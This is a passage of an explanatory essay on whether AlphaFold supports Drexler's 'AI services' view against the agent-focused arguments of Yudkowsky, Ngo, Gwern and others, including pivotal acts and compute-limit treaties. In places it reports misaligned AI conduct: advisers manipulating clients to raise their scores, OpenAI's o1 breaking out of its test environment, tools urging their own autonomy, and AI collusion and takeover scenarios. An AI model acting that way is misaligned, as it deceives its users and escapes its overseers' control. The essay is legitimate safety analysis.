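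The model includes agents, such as robots and automated negotiators, that customers can get for specified jobs. Drexler argues only that general ability doesn't require an agent with open-ended goals, and he writes that such agents "offer no compelling value" over a full set of services. He presents the model partly as a description of how people already develop AI and partly as advice to continue that way. He doesn't call it safe, since services could help someone build a dangerous agent, give criminals new powers, or flood people with messages designed to seduce them.

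### From a drug target to a candidate molecule

Soares had opened a paper with the example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal would stop the system from stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replied by applying the services model to medical research. He argued that curing cancer involves a very large number of different tasks, and that he could hardly imagine developers training one system on all of them as if they were a single task.

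The following example is not Drexler's own, but it illustrates what he meant, using the structure he gives for design work. Suppose a research group wants a drug for an inherited disease.

1. One service searches genetic and clinical data and ranks proteins by how strongly the evidence links them to the disease. The group picks one, taking into account the cost and the number of patients who might benefit.
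2. AlphaFold receives the protein's sequence and returns a structure with confidence scores. If the scores are low around the place where a drug would bind, the group asks a laboratory to measure the structure.
3. A generative model proposes, say, 100,000 small molecules that might fit there.
4. Other services estimate how tightly each molecule would bind, whether it would be toxic and whether a chemist could make it. Together they cut the list to 50.
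5. A laboratory makes and tests the 50, and the results go back into the third and fourth steps for another round.
6. After several rounds, the group chooses a candidate molecule and decides whether to begin animal tests.

Drexler calls the loop in the middle generate-and-test and makes it the core of his design system. He would add a conversational service that turns the group's wishes into technical specifications, and a library that stores earlier designs for reuse.

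Each service in this project has its own measure of success. AlphaFold's training score would have been the same whether every patient recovered or none did. The group aims to cure the disease, but that aim is not part of any system's training objective, so kidnapping test subjects would not improve any system's score.

But somebody has to notice that the low confidence score matters, that the molecules fail because the protein changes shape, or that the group chose the wrong protein, and here people do. Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services, and how much a coordinator resembles an agent depends on its task. A coordinator asked to propose the next 50 molecules for less than $100,000 resembles the other services, but one asked to find a drug that works, with years to do it and control over laboratories, is close to the system in Soares's example.

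Even a coordinator that only gives advice might learn to manipulate the people it advises. Drexler has a partial remedy. Let V be the value of the result if the client follows a piece of advice, and p the probability that the client follows it. An adviser that its makers score on results will maximise

p × V,

so it can gain by being more persuasive. Suppose a candidate molecule is worth 10 units, and the group would accept an honest description of it half the time and an exaggerated one 90% of the time. Exaggerating raises the adviser's score from 5 to 9. Drexler would have developers score the adviser on V alone, the value on condition that the client follows the advice. The score is then 10 either way, and exaggeration earns nothing.

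This works if developers can estimate V accurately. In practice they would see results only from clients who took the advice, so an adviser could improve its record by discouraging clients with difficult problems. Drexler himself points out that advisers competing for customers also have a reason to appeal to them, regardless of how they score in training.

### What Drexler wrote about AlphaFold

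Drexler has written about AlphaFold in connection with nanotechnology rather than AI services. In 1981 he proposed that people could learn to design proteins, use them to build molecular machines, and eventually manufacture large objects with every atom in its intended place. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, credits AlphaFold and newer generative models for protein design with removing an obstacle that had held up this plan for forty years. He adds that the plan still needs a long period of development, through several generations of materials and devices. He also says that readers can set the essay aside when considering his wider argument about AI, which doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

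Drexler did not offer AlphaFold as evidence for the services model. He came closest in 2023, when he looked back at his 2019 report and listed protein structure prediction and design among the AI services he expected to keep expanding. His later restatement of the model, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, doesn't mention AlphaFold.

AlphaFold still fits the services model closely. It performs one bounded task, and the system that trained it is separate from the program biologists run. Its training also included a small example of the distributed improvement Drexler described. DeepMind trained a second network partly on a first network's predictions, so one network helped improve another without either modifying itself.

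AlphaFold is still thin evidence for the services model, because the model is a claim about whole sets of tasks. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine could be superhuman at one task and harmless. Drexler has to show that many such machines together can do what a unified agent could do, at a similar cost, and a single service can't establish that, however good it is.

Ngo saw a parallel between Drexler's work on nanotechnology and his work on AI. Drexler argued for something more like a factory than the tiny self-copying machines people once associated with nanotechnology, and for a network of services rather than a self-improving superintelligence.

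### Joining the services together

Ngo talked with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on CAIS* (2019), and Drexler commented on the drafts. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people at most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He thought deep learning might keep succeeding at tasks with plentiful data without producing systems that could reason in general ways. For example, a program could learn to imitate lawyers from court documents and replace most of them without understanding the law as they do.

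But he expected the first strongly superhuman general system to be an agent with open-ended goals. This is compatible with what he told Yudkowsky in 2021, which was mostly about the years before such a system. He argued against Drexler that when services are more powerful, it is harder to ensure that each one is safe by itself, and when they are less powerful, it is harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

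AlphaFold seems to escape the dilemma, since it is both very powerful at its task and safe by itself. This is possible because its task requires knowledge only of proteins. A service that runs a drug project would also need knowledge of laboratories, money and the people it works for, so the dilemma would apply to it.

Ngo gave several reasons for thinking that services would be hard to combine. Many tasks don't split cleanly. As he wrote his comments, he had to constantly revise his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly, and that would be the kind of AGI people worry about.

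Drexler's report argues that human organisations already divide up engineering projects, and that a unified agent would have to do the same work internally. He writes, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Ngo agreed that an AGI might consist of modules, but doubted that people could specify the best modules or even understand them. He argued that if a service doesn't need a known task, then each lobe of the human brain counts as a service, and the combination is as dangerous as any other mind.

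AlphaFold's history gives Ngo's side a little support. In DeepMind's first version, which competed in 2018, a network predicted the distances between amino acids and a separate procedure then folded the chain to match. AlphaFold 2 does the whole job with one network trained on the final coordinates, and it is far more accurate. DeepMind also made many other changes, so joint training doesn't explain all of the improvement. Drexler also doesn't object to training a single service end to end. The evidence would count against him only if one network outperformed the whole series of services that leads from target to candidate molecule, and developers have far less data on successful drugs to train it on than they have on protein structures.

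Ngo's most serious objection was that an overseer combining modules for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and would probably have to work over very long periods to carry out complex plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that the real disagreement would then be about whether an overseer divided this way could compete.

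In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler does more or less what Ngo guessed. He models his proposal on institutions, which can send a spacecraft to the Moon although no one person understands the whole project. Several AI systems would draft rival plans and criticise each other's, and people would choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised systems would then carry out the parts of the chosen plan with fixed budgets and limited authority, while others monitored the results. He thinks collusion would be difficult because the systems would have opposing roles and different training.

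People might not stay in that arrangement. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. The company would have no reason to keep paying that executive, and it might merge its narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value, which is an unbounded goal. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and told Ngo that he considered it more relevant than other threats. They disagree about how likely it is, and Drexler predicts in his report that senior decision-makers will generally want to keep their authority.

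Ngo also thought that safety researchers should concentrate on agents even if services come first, because agents are more likely to cause a catastrophe. In his illustration, cutting a 50% risk by 10% removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by 90% removes 4.5. Drexler answers that the first dangerous agents would appear in a world where people already have superhuman services for surveillance, strategy and defence, and far more resources than the agents. Ngo expected agents to overtake services eventually and thought the services model would be most useful as a research agenda.

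### Whether agents outcompete tools

The commercial argument for agents is older than Drexler's report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent essayist Gwern argues that Tool AIs, which only compute answers while people approve and carry out every action, will lose to systems that act and learn for themselves. His reason is that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", meaning that doing well at any problem involves choosing actions and learning from their results.

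Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, raised a related doubt in his otherwise favourable *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report. Animals and people choose where to look, and people also choose which books to read, whose advice to ask for and which part of a problem to try first. AIs had handled difficult problems without making such choices, and Alexander wondered whether they could always do so.

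AlphaFold 2 involved almost no decisions of this kind, and half a century of laboratory work had already produced its training examples. In the drug project, by contrast, the choice of which 50 molecules to make determines what the group learns next. Gwern's argument is therefore much stronger for the later steps of the project than for structure prediction.

Whether people keep making the decisions also depends on speed. Suppose one round of making and testing molecules takes two weeks and the group spends a day deciding what to make next. Removing the people would save about 7% of the time. If a robotic laboratory cuts the round to six hours, that day takes up 80% of the time, and the group will be tempted to let the software decide. Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, but he thinks strategy is slow enough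 for people to stay in charge. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one.

Alexander was not convinced. He thought a tool that learned from past examples and handed its plans to a person might make a paperclip company 10% more effective, while an agent could find entirely new strategies. That difference would create pressure to build the agent, and he wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler thinks the agent should be compared with a full set of services, including ones that invent strategies, so he doesn't have to claim that a single tool can match it.

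A tool could also recommend that its owner make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Drexler's method of scoring advice by its value if the client accepts it doesn't prevent this, because a plan that gives the system more autonomy could score highest without any manipulation. The client would still have to recognize the danger and reject the plan.

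Alexander had two further doubts about training. Some problems, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples, and people tackle them with common sense gathered from thousands of other domains. Drexler agreed that such problems might require new kinds of AI with broad models of the world, but thought these could still be services. Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services, since developers might get a broad reasoner by letting it practise in simulated worlds, much as evolution produced people. Later developments partly support Drexler's view on this point, since language models got their broad knowledge mainly from predicting text.

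Alexander mentions another worry, from Christiano, that has nothing to do with agents. AI services may be much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones such as being useful to readers. AlphaFold is an example of how measurement helps, because DeepMind chose a problem with a clear test of success. If Christiano is right, the services that work as well as AlphaFold will tend to be those with measurable goals.

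Yudkowsky and Soares argue more bluntly against seeing AIs as just tools in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't make AIs docile tools by wishing for it, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven systems. They also point out that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want that. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

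That example somewhat weakens Drexler's case for bounded tasks. The test was a limited task, and o1 went outside its limits to finish it. A deadline and a budget remove the reasons for gathering power indefinitely, but they don't stop a system from using unexpected means in the time it has. AlphaFold can't do anything similar because it can only output coordinates and confidence scores. That restriction contributes at least as much to its safety as the limits on its task do. Drexler also recommends restricting the information and resources a system receives, but this is harder when the system's job is to write code or run a laboratory.

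### General models as services

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, and did not anticipate what followed. The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, agrees with much of the report but finds that it neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the essay, the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

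AlphaFold 2 belongs to that older picture, since nobody can adapt it to translation. DeepMind, which made this best example of a specialised service, has now broken up the AlphaFold team and is putting at least some of its effort into a general model by building assistants for scientists on Gemini. The two approaches can be combined, since a general model can call AlphaFold when a task requires a protein structure.

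A commenter on the essay thought the history vindicated Drexler's opponents, and wrote that Yudkowsky's model from about 2017 looked more prophetic. The commenter quoted him imagining a research AI that seems to obey orders while several things go wrong inside it. Yudkowsky had pictured neural networks working on a representation of the world that other neural networks had built, and general models do have something like that. He had also pictured parts of the system modifying themselves, which is not how developers usually deploy language models.

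Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 language models had shown him that one general technology could provide many. He also accepted that they had seriously weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. But he kept his main claim, arguing that general models make it easier to provide bounded services because developers adapt them to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

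In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI has continued to develop towards services. Many leading systems now consist of several components, and he reads the workflows that companies call "agentic" as ways of organising work on particular tasks, not as systems pursuing goals of their own. He accepts the classic arguments about power-seeking for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but thinks such goals come from design choices and not from capability itself.

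A program that spends several hours fixing a software bug and then stops could count as either an agent or a service. Gwern would call it an agent because it chooses its own actions and responds to the results, while Drexler would call it a service because someone assigned it a task that came to an end. It has little agency as long as nothing carries over to the next job, but that becomes harder to establish as jobs get longer and systems keep notes between them.

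### Tool AI as a policy

Drexler thought that people would have little reason to build open-ended agents. Others who prefer tools expect the market to favour agents and want governments to intervene. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposed limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and wanted them to build powerful tools that humans control.

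AlphaFold would easily pass Aguirre's test because it is extremely capable in one field and has neither autonomy nor generality. A policy like his could therefore keep much of the benefit of results like AlphaFold's. The difficult case is again a system that connects the tools, such as a language model that reads the literature, runs AlphaFold and orders experiments. That model is general and fairly intelligent, so whether it breaks the rule depends on how much autonomy its users give it, which they can change from day to day. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they would apply to a general model whether people used it as a tool or as an agent. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a general system without autonomy.

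If Gwern is right that agents are more efficient and more valuable, a country or company that gives them up under a ban puts itself at a disadvantage, and every competitor has a reason to cheat. If Drexler is right that a good set of services can do the same work, those who comply lose little and the ban is much easier to keep. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how far specialised tools can get in research without an agent to direct them.

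## The view that such results do not bear on transformative tasks

Yudkowsky accepted that a machine can be superhuman at one task and harmless, but he doubted that any such machine could carry out a transformative task, one that would change the course of the world, such as automating research as a whole. Among these tasks, he cared most about the pivotal act, because he thought humanity would probably not survive without one. On this view, more results like AlphaFold are welcome but offer little reassurance, because none of them makes the world safe from the first dangerous system.

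### Why survival would need a pivotal act

In the first of the MIRI conversations, Ngo asked what types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied that, in the best case, only a few organisations have AGI at first, and all of them choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After three months to two years, too many others have the technology, and one of them makes it that powerful. In his view, someone therefore has to use the interval to prevent this.

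He thought people couldn't do this by themselves, because if they could, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act. An AI would have to help, and be powerful enough for its help to be decisive. He therefore wanted to find the act that needed the least dangerous AI.

His standard example of a pivotal act was to build tiny self-replicating machines that work in the open air and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI. He said he did not plan to do this. He used the example to show how much power a pivotal act takes. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align, but he didn't name it because he expected people to find it just as politically unacceptable. This makes his position hard to check, since it depends on how much ability the easiest pivotal act requires.

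### The safe rock and the aliens' proof

Ngo proposed several ways to limit a system, such as training it only on short tasks so that it never learns to pursue anything for long. Yudkowsky thought some of these limits were sensible, but he kept asking "what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?" He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build Ngo "a very safe rock". Three days later he gave the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. The program is perfectly safe and produces a high-level plan, but it leaves all the work to Ngo.

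Yudkowsky then described a world in which a harmless system would be enough. In it, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People could try to build a shallow mathematician that would memorise a huge number of proof patterns by practising against itself, search very widely, and never understand mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. He said that if anyone showed him a pivotal act that required only proving a theorem, he would switch to it at once.

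So he was willing to believe in a safe system with superhuman ability at something very hard. The aliens are the fictional part of his story, and the proof leads to a rescue only because of them. On Earth, a proof of the ABC conjecture would excite number theorists, but AI companies would carry on as before.

His third case was science that uses only data the system had no part in producing, such as results from a particle accelerator "you neither built nor ran yourself". He could see no pivotal act that needed only this. AlphaFold learned from data of this kind, though Yudkowsky did not make the connection. If a later version predicted every protein's shape perfectly, drug companies would find some medicines sooner and biologists would save years of work, but a careless company could still train a dangerous AI. By Yudkowsky's test, even perfect structure prediction would be in the same category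 as the rock.

On 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the one route by which protein folding might have led to a pivotal act. Ngo asked what separates solving protein folding from designing nanotechnology that, say, assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky marked the question as possibly crucial. He said that if designing protein factories that build smaller factories that build nanomachines involved no new kind of problem, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3. That system was then hypothetical, and he expected it to be "just as safe as AlphaFold 2". He did not think they could, because he expected the later steps to require new concepts that such a system cannot invent. The AlphaFold 3 that DeepMind released in 2024 can help people design molecular machines but does not design them itself.

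Yudkowsky considered a specialised AI that might build nanosystems as a beaver builds dams, with abilities for that one job and no general ability to learn new domains. He thought this was possible in principle, but that it would not happen by default and was not the easiest way to get an AI that can design nanotechnology. He rated it one of the more plausible lucky surprises that one could name in advance. He still refused to plan on it, saying that someone whose model predicts disaster doesn't get to start believing in a particular miracle.

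### Nonwet water

On 5 September Ngo suggested that research is less dangerous than action because it involves "solving intellectual problems" rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He said an intellectual problem becomes dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a subject in which dangerous strategies are easy to find.

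Three days later, Ngo returned to the question and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without choosing its outputs for their consequences. Yudkowsky answered that this was asking for "nonwet water". He thought that anything that reliably finds a route to a difficult outcome has in effect searched for it. He gave the example of an AI that designs nanomachines. The same machines would be built whether the AI sent its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retyped them into an email.

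In his exchange with Shah that November, Yudkowsky used the phrase again about safely weak systems doing world-saving work, but said it applied "almost everywhere", which leaves room for exceptions. Shah had called the idea plausible in his summary, and he pointed out that he took the word from Yudkowsky's remark about plausible miracles. He guessed Yudkowsky's point was that it would still be a miracle.

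The phrase rests on a dilemma that Yudkowsky put to Ngo. If people could have thought of the world-saving plan themselves, why haven't they carried it out? If they couldn't, the AI that found it must have understood many complicated things about the world and steered accurately through them, and it would be very dangerous if it steered anywhere other than where its makers hoped.

AlphaFold shows that the second half doesn't hold for every kind of problem. Researchers failed for fifty years to calculate protein shapes reliably, and the system that succeeded did so without having to plan. This would not have surprised Yudkowsky, whose shallow mathematician is another example. So the difficulty of a task doesn't settle whether a system that can do it is dangerous. The important question is whether any world-saving task is more like predicting a structure than like planning. The claim that no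 such task exists, unlike the claim that water is wet, depends on how thoroughly people have looked for one. Yudkowsky had looked and found none, and Ngo had not yet worked out a detailed candidate.

### Large profits and an unchanged economy

Yudkowsky expected narrow AI to make some people much richer, but he did not expect it to enrich everyone enough to change the world without any decisive act. In a later conversation that autumn, he predicted that companies would find many products that combine human workers with one thing a machine does better, and would collect "trivial billion-dollar payouts" with little effect on world output. He thought that before AGI, machines would not be able to do whole new things that depend on many different abilities at once.

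His other reason concerned law more than technology. He believed the economy could already be twice its size if the law allowed people to build houses and hire workers freely. Narrow AI might raise the potential size to four times the current one, but it would not change the law. Investors would therefore avoid housing and medicine and put their money into unregulated industries. His example was "waifutech" (artificial romantic companions), where he imagined profits of $36 billion.

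AlphaFold is used in drug development, one of the regulated industries Yudkowsky mentioned. It shortens an early step in finding a drug, but the company must still run trials on patients and persuade a regulator. Even if Yudkowsky was wrong and narrow systems raised output enormously, his argument about survival would be unaffected. A richer world could afford better safety research, but it would also have more money for training dangerous systems. His prediction does matter for a ban, because it implies that existing regulation would have prevented some of the growth lost by limiting AI to narrow uses.

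### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Yudkowsky asked Ngo what knowledge, rather than ignorance, led him to think alignment should be achievable. Ngo agreed the question was fair but objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". If survival requires one extraordinary act within a short period, the optimist has to describe that act, and every failure to do so counts as evidence for the pessimist. Many dangers have receded through a series of smaller measures that nobody could have listed in advance. Ngo accepted the framing for the sake of discussion. Yudkowsky said he thought many people were optimistic because they imagined saving the world with less dangerous tasks.

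Ngo also suggested two milder pivotal acts. An AI might help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or it might produce evidence of the danger convincing enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI would contribute little to it. He also argued that an AI that could persuade leaders so reliably would be skilled at manipulating people, which he called about the worst domain to try to align.

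Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject of governments later that autumn, comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Ngo remarked that if someone in the 1930s had described the next eighty years to Yudkowsky, he would have called the story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. But he argued that nobody gains from starting a nuclear war, whereas AGI would produce more and more wealth as its owners increased its power, until at some unknown point it destroyed everything. He added that narrow AI might be more like nuclear power stations. A country can get richer by building more of them, and some designs help to spread weapons, but none would end the world if its output were raised too far. This is probably the closest he came to describing systems like AlphaFold in general as an acceptable technology.

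Soares thought there were two large disagreements behind the debate. One was whether general problem-solving ability quickly takes AI from harmless to frightening, and the other was how easy it would be to end the period of danger with politics or harmless AI alone. AlphaFold bears somewhat on the first, because it is powerful but lacks that general ability, and hardly at all on the second, which depends mostly on governments.

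### Shah's reply about partial measures

Shah's argument that imperfect safeguards raise the level at which an AI becomes lethal is easier to follow with two quantities, which are not in his own text. Let L be the level of ability at which an AI is likely to cause extinction, and P the level at which it can carry out a pivotal act. People can use AI to end the danger only if

P < L.

Yudkowsky expected the capability level at which an AI becomes lethal (L) to be lower than the level at which it is strong enough to help (P). Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that safeguards would raise L above P. If L is 60 and P is 80 on an arbitrary scale, three safeguards that each raise L by 8 would bring it to 84. An AI between 80 and 84 would then be strong enough to help but not yet lethal.

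Yudkowsky's answer, in the same notation, is that many safeguards also raise P. He told Shah that having a system only write plans for people to carry out is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world in human hands. If the plans are too weak to have large effects, the system is "strategically isomorphic to a rock". A limit that removes 20 points of dangerous ability also removes 20 points of useful ability, so the gap stays the same. AlphaFold is an extreme case, because restricting a system to protein structures makes it almost impossible for the system to cause extinction by itself or to perform a pivotal act.

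But this does not apply equally to every safeguard. In the November exchange, Shah gave examples that would not weaken the main system at all. One AI assistant would label a neural network's internal components in terms people can understand. Another would rewrite the network as readable code, and a third would search for inputs that make it behave badly. He thought these assistants could encode a lot of knowledge about networks without being very general or consequentialist, which would make them AlphaFold-style results in alignment research.

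Yudkowsky divided "AI that helps with alignment" into three kinds. A very intelligent system might produce a complete method for building a safe superintelligence, which would be pivotal and lethal. A weak one might help with literature reviews, which would be "safe, weak, unpivotal". If reviews were enough to save the world, he said, people should already be spending $50 million on them. Shah's tools belonged to the third kind, ingenious ways to translate a network into human terms. Yudkowsky didn't call these tools dangerous, but he said that this had always been the plan and that he expected it to fail, because better tools would only give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, with no way to make it stop.

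In his summary the next day, Shah said he thought such tools would help significantly, in the sense of reducing the risk, while Yudkowsky thought they would not help enough to turn a situation that needs a miracle into one with a workable plan. These views are compatible, since a tool that cut the chance of extinction from 90% to 85% would help significantly by Shah's measure but still leave the world without a workable plan by Yudkowsky's. Shah attributed the disagreement to their different views of how hard alignment was, though Soares was less sure that this explained it.

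If no pivotal act is necessary, P drops out of the comparison. Every increase in L then gives people more time, and safe tools are valuable to the extent that they help, even if they are not decisive. A pivotal act could be unnecessary because alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks, because a lethal AGI does not follow the first one so quickly, or because governments agree to stop. In that last case, AlphaFold would matter for a different reason, as evidence that a world that gave up the most dangerous systems could keep some of the benefits of AI.

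### Exemptions for narrow AI in proposed bans

By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking governments to do roughly what he had called politically unrealistic in 2021. In the *TIME* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky 2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if this happened, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had occurred.

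He said that with complete freedom to write the law, he might make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Its makers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop before it began "talking or planning". He added that he would drop this exception immediately if it complicated the issue even slightly.

AlphaFold 2 would meet the conditions, although the passage doesn't mention it. It learned from protein sequences and structures, and it can neither talk nor plan. The conditions also follow from Yudkowsky's worries in 2021. Text from the internet teaches a system about people, whom it could then manipulate, and he thought planning would carry over from one domain to another. A system that meets the conditions may still be intelligent in its own field, but it has little chance to learn that the field is part of a larger world.

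The exception would not protect against misuse. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of tools that estimate how deadly a virus is or how easily it spreads. These tools help vaccine developers, but someone could also use them to design a more dangerous virus, so NTI recommends controlling who gets access to them. Yudkowsky's conditions concern what a system might do by itself, and he told Ngo in 2021 that many people were more worried about biotechnology than he was. A government worried about both misuse and what a system might do by itself would need a separate rule for biological tools.

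The title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about using anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. AlphaFold is better than people at one cognitive task, so the claim doesn't apply to it.

The same distinction shapes *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four members of MIRI's technical governance team. They think humanity would probably survive the risks of increasingly capable tools, but they see a greater risk in systems that stop being passive tools. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using current, safe AI. Under this proposal,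 governments would end the danger without any AI having to perform a pivotal act.

Their limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed without either |

AlphaFold 2 would probably have been in the bottom row. Its developers trained the final network for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^21 operations even if the chips ran at top speed throughout. Biologists could also keep running it, because Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and AlphaFold needs only one graphics processor.

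The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could prohibit larger biological models. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale reported training the largest version of its protein model ESM3 with slightly more than 10^24 operations. The model learned from data about proteins, so it might well qualify for the exception in the *TIME* essay, but its training would exceed the agreement's limit. A computing limit is much easier to verify than a limit on subject matter, since inspectors can count chips but would have to examine the data and the finished system to establish that its abilities are limited to biology. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable over time.

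They would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which may be harder to reconcile with systems like AlphaFold. They say the restrictions should be narrow and cover work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. But AlphaFold 2 owed much of its accuracy to a new network design, and a design invented for proteins may prove useful for general models. Regulators would have to judge whether it would be useful before anyone had tried it.

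## The view that AlphaFold says little about open-ended research

People who see no need for a pivotal act can still doubt that AlphaFold is strong evidence of how far AI can automate science. Nielsen's *How is AI impacting science?* (2023) called AlphaFold 2 a "concrete prototype" for how AI may affect discovery. Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 lacked the abilities that matter most for discovery, and Ngo largely came to agree in a conversation that MIRI published in February 2022. They were discussing open-ended research, in which researchers have to find the questions, concepts and experiments themselves.

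### What inventing nanotechnology would take

Yudkowsky's standard example of open-ended research was nanotechnology. In *AGI ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he imagines an AI emailing DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. The AI then gets somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that can build better machines. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and he says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2.

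AlphaFold made one step of that story more believable, but the invention itself was still missing. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky doubted that any way of inventing nanotechnology relied only on shallow thinking, or at least any way that people would find before they built an AI capable of deep thinking. Ngo asked if he would name the mental steps in public. Yudkowsky was reluctant, because he thought an accurate account of general intelligence would help people build it. He gave a list that he hoped was too vague to be useful to AI developers:

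- thinking outside the box
- throwing away generalisations that governed earlier answers, and even earlier questions
- inventing new ways to represent the questions
- working out which questions to ask
- making plans to answer them

He added that the inventor would have to do all this in unfamiliar domains, where nobody could train a system directly because simulating a billion examples would cost too much. He also asked why a system with these abilities would not notice that humans exist, or notice itself.

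Ngo asked what the finished invention would look like as a body of knowledge. He compared it to a car, which has thousands of parts that each do one job, and suggested that early engine builders hardly needed the deep principles behind their machines. Yudkowsky replied that this was false, because steam engines did not work well until engineers understood quantities of heat and how heat flows. Ngo accepted the correction, but he could have defended part of his claim. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a general theory of heat engines. Yudkowsky's claim fits James Watt better, since Watt measured quantities of heat in the 1760s while working on his much more efficient engine. The history suggests that tinkering can produce a crude machine before anyone understands the principles, provided that people can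 build many bad ones.

For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky expected the result to resemble *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on molecular machinery, with corrections where Drexler had guessed wrong. Ngo had not read the book, but he inferred that somebody would have to find the equations that govern such systems. Yudkowsky said the new ideas might be equations or other abstract concepts. He expected them to be of a familiar kind, but with content nobody yet knew. Entropy was such a concept in the nineteenth century, when physicists already understood what a physical quantity was but did not yet have that one.

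Ngo then concluded that something like AlphaFold does "only a very small proportion of the work", because it cannot generate new abstract concepts that are powerful enough. Yudkowsky agreed emphatically, writing, "That is why DeepMind did not take over the world last year." He added that AlphaFold lacks the concepts, the machinery to invent them, and the machinery to do anything with them.

Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", but expected people to keep finding cleverer ways to combine narrow systems that did more and more of the work. The nanotechnology example had also made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in what AI can do, and made him expect general intelligence to arrive later, leaving more time for narrow AI to be useful. A little later he wondered how much of the example's appeal came from a vague feeling that "intelligence is magic".

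Yudkowsky and Ngo still disagreed about how useful it is to have most of the pieces. Yudkowsky said that science has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it needs all of them, as a Lego model needs every block. Ngo had argued earlier in the conversation that people would fill the gaps left by AI at every stage, so progress would be fairly smooth. Both points can be true. If machines did nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, but it could not get past any step that required a concept beyond the people involved. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence about how much faster people might do research with AI than about what AI could do without them.

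### Who took the steps on the list

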